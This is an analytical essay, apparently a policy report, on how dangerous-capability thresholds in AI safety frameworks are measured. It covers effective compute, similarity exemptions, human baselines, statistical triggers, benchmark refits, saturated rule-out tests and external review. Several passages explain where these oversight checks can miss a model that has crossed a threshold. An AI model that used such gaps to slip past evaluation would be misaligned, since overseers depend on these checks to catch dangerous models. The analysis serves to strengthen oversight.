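| Training compute | EU AI Act, California's SB 53 | The arithmetic in one training run with a fixed number |
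| Effective compute | Early Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies | A new model's performance with that of an older method at various sizes |
| Similarity | EU Code of Practice | A new model with one already assessed |
| Human performance | Anthropic's weapons and research thresholds | A model with people of a given skill |
| Pace of progress | Anthropic's research threshold | Recent gains with earlier or expected ones |

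### From raw compute to effective compute

A developer can count the arithmetic operations in a training run without testing the model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$. These thresholds are easy to apply because new benchmarks and tokenizers don't affect them.

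But better methods get more capability out of the same compute. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, a training run of $10^{25}$ operations two years from now will match one that would take $1.6\times10^{26}$ today, so models below a fixed compute threshold will become more capable. The AI Act's underlying definition has the opposite problem. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), explains that a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models of its kind. A model can therefore stop meeting the definition when its competitors improve, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

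Companies' early policies used effective compute, which accounts for better methods as well as raw compute. From October 2024, Anthropic's rule was to assess models comprehensively after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The earlier three-month limit had led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. Under its first framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute.

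Effective compute is the amount of training compute that an older method would have needed to reach the new model's performance. To calculate it, an analyst needs a scale of performance and a reference recipe, meaning one way of training models at several sizes. If capability under that recipe rises by $g$ points for each tenfold increase in compute, a model that is $\Delta$ points better than the last one assessed has

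$$10^{\Delta/g}$$

times its effective compute. Suppose the new model is 5 points better. If $g$ is 8, its effective compute is 4.2 times as large, so the fourfold rule requires an assessment. With a recipe for which $g$ is 10, the increase is only 3.2 times and the rule doesn't apply. The scale matters too. The SuperBPE model, for example, would show no gain in effective compute over its ordinary counterpart if analysts measured performance in bits per byte, but a clear gain if they used task scores.

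These choices also make estimates of yearly efficiency gains very uncertain. From three families of LLaMA, Meta's open models, Ho and colleagues estimated gains of about 5×, 4× and 20× a year, with intervals that together spanned 1× to 50×. The table shows how soon the fourfold rule would require a new assessment at each rate, if a developer kept its training compute constant:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time to a fourfold increase |
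|---|---|
| 1× (no gain) | Never |
| 4× | 12 months |
| 5× | 10 months |
| 20× | 6 months |
| 50× | 4 months |

Anthropic's first policy also required a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous level. The company dropped that number in 2024 because evaluation methods were not mature enough to support a precise one. Its current policy has no effective-compute trigger. It requires Anthropic to publish a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than every model it has already analyzed, and Anthropic decides case by case what counts as significant.

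### Similarity to a model already assessed

The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports if needed to assess or reduce risks. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an assessed one. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can also skip independent external evaluation of such a model. The judgment that a model is similarly safe or safer rests on benchmark results and on characteristics such as architecture, which a company typically knows only for its own models.

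This comparison does not require equal units, but it is easy to get wrong. Finding no significant difference between two models does not show that they are similar. Suppose the new model is really 3 points better and the standard error of the difference is 2 points. A standard significance test would miss the difference about two times in three, and a less precise test would miss it more often. A safer rule would require the company to show, with 95% confidence, that the new model is at most 3 points better. Imprecise measurements would then make the exemption harder to get.

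Small gains can also add up. If a company compares each model only with its predecessor, five gains of 2 points will leave it with a model 10 points above the last one that had a full assessment. Comparing each new model with the last fully assessed one reveals the total gain.

Tools can cause a similar problem. The Code counts versions of a model with different tools as different versions, and it specifies that comparisons are between single versions. A finding that one version is similar to an assessed model therefore shouldn't automatically cover a later version that can run code.

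### People as the yardstick

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns a model that could help a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is what such a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing that date keeps the baseline from rising as models improve, but it will become harder to find out what people could have done with such old models.

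An earlier version of the threshold, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), covered models that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make such weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview concedes that, read literally, this wording already covered many models, because they made people more productive in general. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was below the threshold it had intended, and changed the wording the following month. Whether a model crosses a threshold can therefore depend as much on the threshold's wording as on the model's test results.

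Thresholds based on human performance also depend on who takes the test. For the RNA sequence design task, Anthropic set levels at the 75th percentile of human participants and at the best participant's score. Mythos Preview's average score fell between the two levels on both parts of the task. The participants came from the leading edge of their field and had two to three hours, so beginners would have set much lower levels. A percentile is a more stable level than the best score, which also depends on how many people take part. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of 10 people will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 will be 2.5 above it.

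### A doubled pace of progress

A model meets Anthropic's research threshold if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have much to do with AI doing the research.

Doubling means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. In a doubled year, it would grow 81-fold.

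Version 3.1 compared the actual pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 added a second condition, that the pace must also be double the "fastest rate of extended progress" the company had seen before AI contributed much, measured over at least three model generations. With invented figures in points per year, and assuming that AI caused the difference, the two versions can disagree:

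| Actual pace | Expected pace without AI | Fastest earlier pace | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 | 15 | Doubled | Not doubled |
| 30 | 14 | 15 | Doubled | Doubled |
| 30 | 14 | 18 | Doubled | Not doubled |

The case in the first row led Anthropic to change the rule. The company argues that if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. It acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

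The new condition is easier to check because the company can observe the earlier pace, whereas it has to guess what would have happened without AI. But using the fastest of several noisy measurements raises the threshold. If the true pace was 15 points a year in each of four earlier periods, and each measurement has a standard error of 2, the fastest measured pace will be about 17 on average, so doubling it will require about 34 points a year instead of 30.

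### An estimate just below the line

Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards at 165 on a capability scale, and a new model's estimate is 162 with a standard error of 2.5. The estimate is 1.2 standard errors below the threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve and nothing else is known about the model, there is about a 12% chance that its true capability is above 165.

Whether to act on that 12% depends on the costs of being wrong. Let $M$ be the cost of missing a model that is over the line and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. If the chance that the model is over the line is $p$, doing nothing has an expected cost of $pM$ and acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$. Acting is cheaper when

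$$p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

The more costly a miss is compared with a false alarm, the further below 165 the developer should act:

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Act if the chance exceeds | Trigger with a standard error of 2.5 | Trigger with a standard error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 165.0 | 165.0 |
| 4 times | 20% | 162.9 | 164.2 |
| 9 times | 10% | 161.8 | 163.7 |
| 19 times | 5% | 160.9 | 163.4 |
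| 99 times | 1% | 159.2 | 162.7 |

A model that scores 162 should trigger action if a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is 4 times as bad. More precise measurement lets the developer act closer to the threshold without taking more risk, so it can save money as well as improve safety.

Different responses can start at different scores. A false alarm does much less harm if it leads to a week of extra testing than if it leads a company to withhold a product, so testing should start at a lower score. Anthropic similarly writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. It meant its research threshold to take effect early in any feedback loop, before progress becomes extreme. A model can therefore cross it while the risk is still low, as METR thought plausible for the company's July models.

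The trigger also has to allow for improvement between assessments. If a developer's best model improves by 15 points a year, it will gain 7.5 points in six months, the longest gap Anthropic allows between its regular risk reports. A developer that checked its models only that often would need a trigger 7.5 points lower than the table suggests. Anthropic reduces this problem by requiring additional analyses between reports for some models that are more capable.

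Errors that affect every test in the same way need a margin too. If differences in tools could plausibly shift the estimate by 2 points, the combined standard error rises from 2.5 to 3.2 and the chance that the model is over the threshold rises from 12% to 17%. Anthropic leans towards false alarms in its automated chemical and biological tests by reporting the highest score from several versions of a model, including one without safeguards. This makes sense for estimating the most a model could do, but such scores don't belong in the same series as averages.

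### When refitting moves a model

A model can also cross a fixed threshold without any change to its own results. The ECI, for example, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If new data lowered the underlying estimate for GPT-5 by the equivalent of 0.6 points, the scale would stretch to keep GPT-5 at 150, and a model that was at 164 would move to just over 165.

Defining a threshold as the capability of a particular model can avoid this problem. If that reference model was originally at 165, the same refit moves it to 166.1, so the model that was at 164 is still below it. The reference model's score could still be wrong, so the reference should be a model that testers have measured on many benchmarks.

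Anthropic refitted its version of the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and used the spread of the results as its error bars. These error bars are probably too narrow for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. For a simple average, the spread from such refits is only half the standard error from choosing a new set of equally varied benchmarks. In the example above, using a standard error of 1.25 instead of 2.5 would cut the apparent chance that the model is over the threshold from 12% to 0.8%.

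The company also refitted the index for each past release date, using only the data available then. This check is especially useful for a threshold because it can show how often the rule would have triggered on a model that scored below the threshold once later data were included.

### General indexes and single dangerous skills

A general index can easily miss a jump in one skill. If 40 benchmarks count equally and a model jumps by 20 points on one of them, the index rises by half a point, well within its usual error. General scores can also overstate a danger. Mythos Preview did better than earlier models on most of Anthropic's biology tests, but worse than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on a test of evading the screening of DNA orders.

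Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber skills, though the company states that its scaling policy did not require this. None of the policy's thresholds at the time was specifically about hacking. Measuring each dangerous skill on a separate scale would help only with the skills that somebody had thought to include.

Even some cyber tests did not show how large the jump was. Mythos Preview saturated Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, by solving every task that Anthropic ran. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. That gap of about 0.9 in log-odds is slightly smaller than the gaps between the same models on questions about scientific figures and screenshots. The jump was much clearer when the models had to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. In earlier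 work, Opus 4.6 managed this only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it very reliably in a test environment without some of the browser's defenses.

The case for general indexes is that they can prompt closer investigation. Anthropic argues that if overall progress has not accelerated, it can be reasonably sure that AI is not causing an acceleration, but that if progress has accelerated, it needs to find out why. When the company's index began rising faster with Mythos Preview, it interviewed the people responsible for the gains and concluded that the gains came from human research.

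This reasoning suits the research threshold better than the weapons thresholds, because faster AI research should eventually produce better models in general. It also fits version 3.4 better than version 3.1, because steady overall progress can hide a large contribution from AI (the first row of the table on the two versions), and that case no longer counts under version 3.4. For weapons, a general index can be a reason to start specialist tests early, but a low score is a poor reason to skip them.

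### Tests that stop ruling anything out

A rule-out test is one that a dangerous model would almost certainly pass, so failing it is good evidence of safety, but passing it is much weaker evidence of danger. Suppose a dangerous model would pass 99% of the time and a harmless one 30% of the time, and that the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test. Failing cuts that chance to 0.2%, while passing raises it to 27%. If harmless models later improve until they pass 98% of the time, a pass leaves the chance at about 10%.

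Anthropic had treated failure on its automated AI research tasks as evidence that a model lacked skills it would need to accelerate research substantially. Mythos Preview passed every level that Anthropic equated with 4 or 8 hours of human work, and two of the three equated with 40 hours. On the third, a task involving a new compiler, it scored 77%, short of the 90% needed to pass. That failure could in principle still rule out some capability, but Anthropic did not use any of these results to decide whether the model had crossed the research threshold.

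Because the tests were no longer informative, Anthropic relied mainly on its experience of using the model. Its responsible scaling officer judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment, and it was less confident in the conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

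It also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Even if the 18 were a random sample of staff, one positive answer would be consistent with 0.1% to 27% of all staff holding that view, so the survey is a weak substitute for a rule-out test. Harder tasks could again provide such a test, but they would have to take people much longer than 40 hours, which makes them expensive to build and to time.

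### Making thresholds more reliable

Freezing the scale is the simplest protection against refits. Testers estimate the difficulty and slope of every item once, then use those values to score all later models. But the frozen items can leak or become too easy, so the scale gets worse at measuring the newest models, which are usually the ones closest to a threshold.

When test items have to change, testers can convert the threshold to the new scale with an overlap study, in which they run the same models on the old and new versions with the same tools and budgets. If the gap between the two versions has a standard deviation of 2 points across models, a conversion based on 4 models has a standard error of 1 point, and one based on 16 models has a standard error of 0.5 points. Some of the models should score close to the threshold, where an error matters most.

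Scales for particular skills are better at detecting a jump in one area, but they use fewer benchmarks and so are less precise. If each benchmark has a standard error of 5 points and the errors are independent, a general index of 25 benchmarks has a standard error of 1 point, while a specialist scale of 4 benchmarks has a standard error of 2.5 points. The specialist scale therefore needs a lower trigger, even though it is more relevant.

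Published intervals let outsiders decide for themselves how to weigh misses against false alarms. A regulator who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm can work out a trigger from an estimate of 162 and a standard error of 2.5, but not from a statement that the model is "below the threshold". The developer should also specify which sources of error the interval includes, since random variation, benchmark choice and differences in tools can each change the decision.

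Outside review can catch mistakes that the developer missed or has an interest in overlooking, but its value depends on how much access the reviewers have. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. It drafted the summary and approved the final text, but Anthropic could edit the draft in between. METR had much fuller access for its longer assessment in October.

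Anthropic's current policy sets stricter conditions for a full external review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they receive the risk report with only legally necessary redactions. They publish their own commentary, which also covers whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. This review is mandatory only if the report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it, so if it wrongly decides that a model hasn't, the review most likely to find the mistake might not be required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review even when one isn't required.
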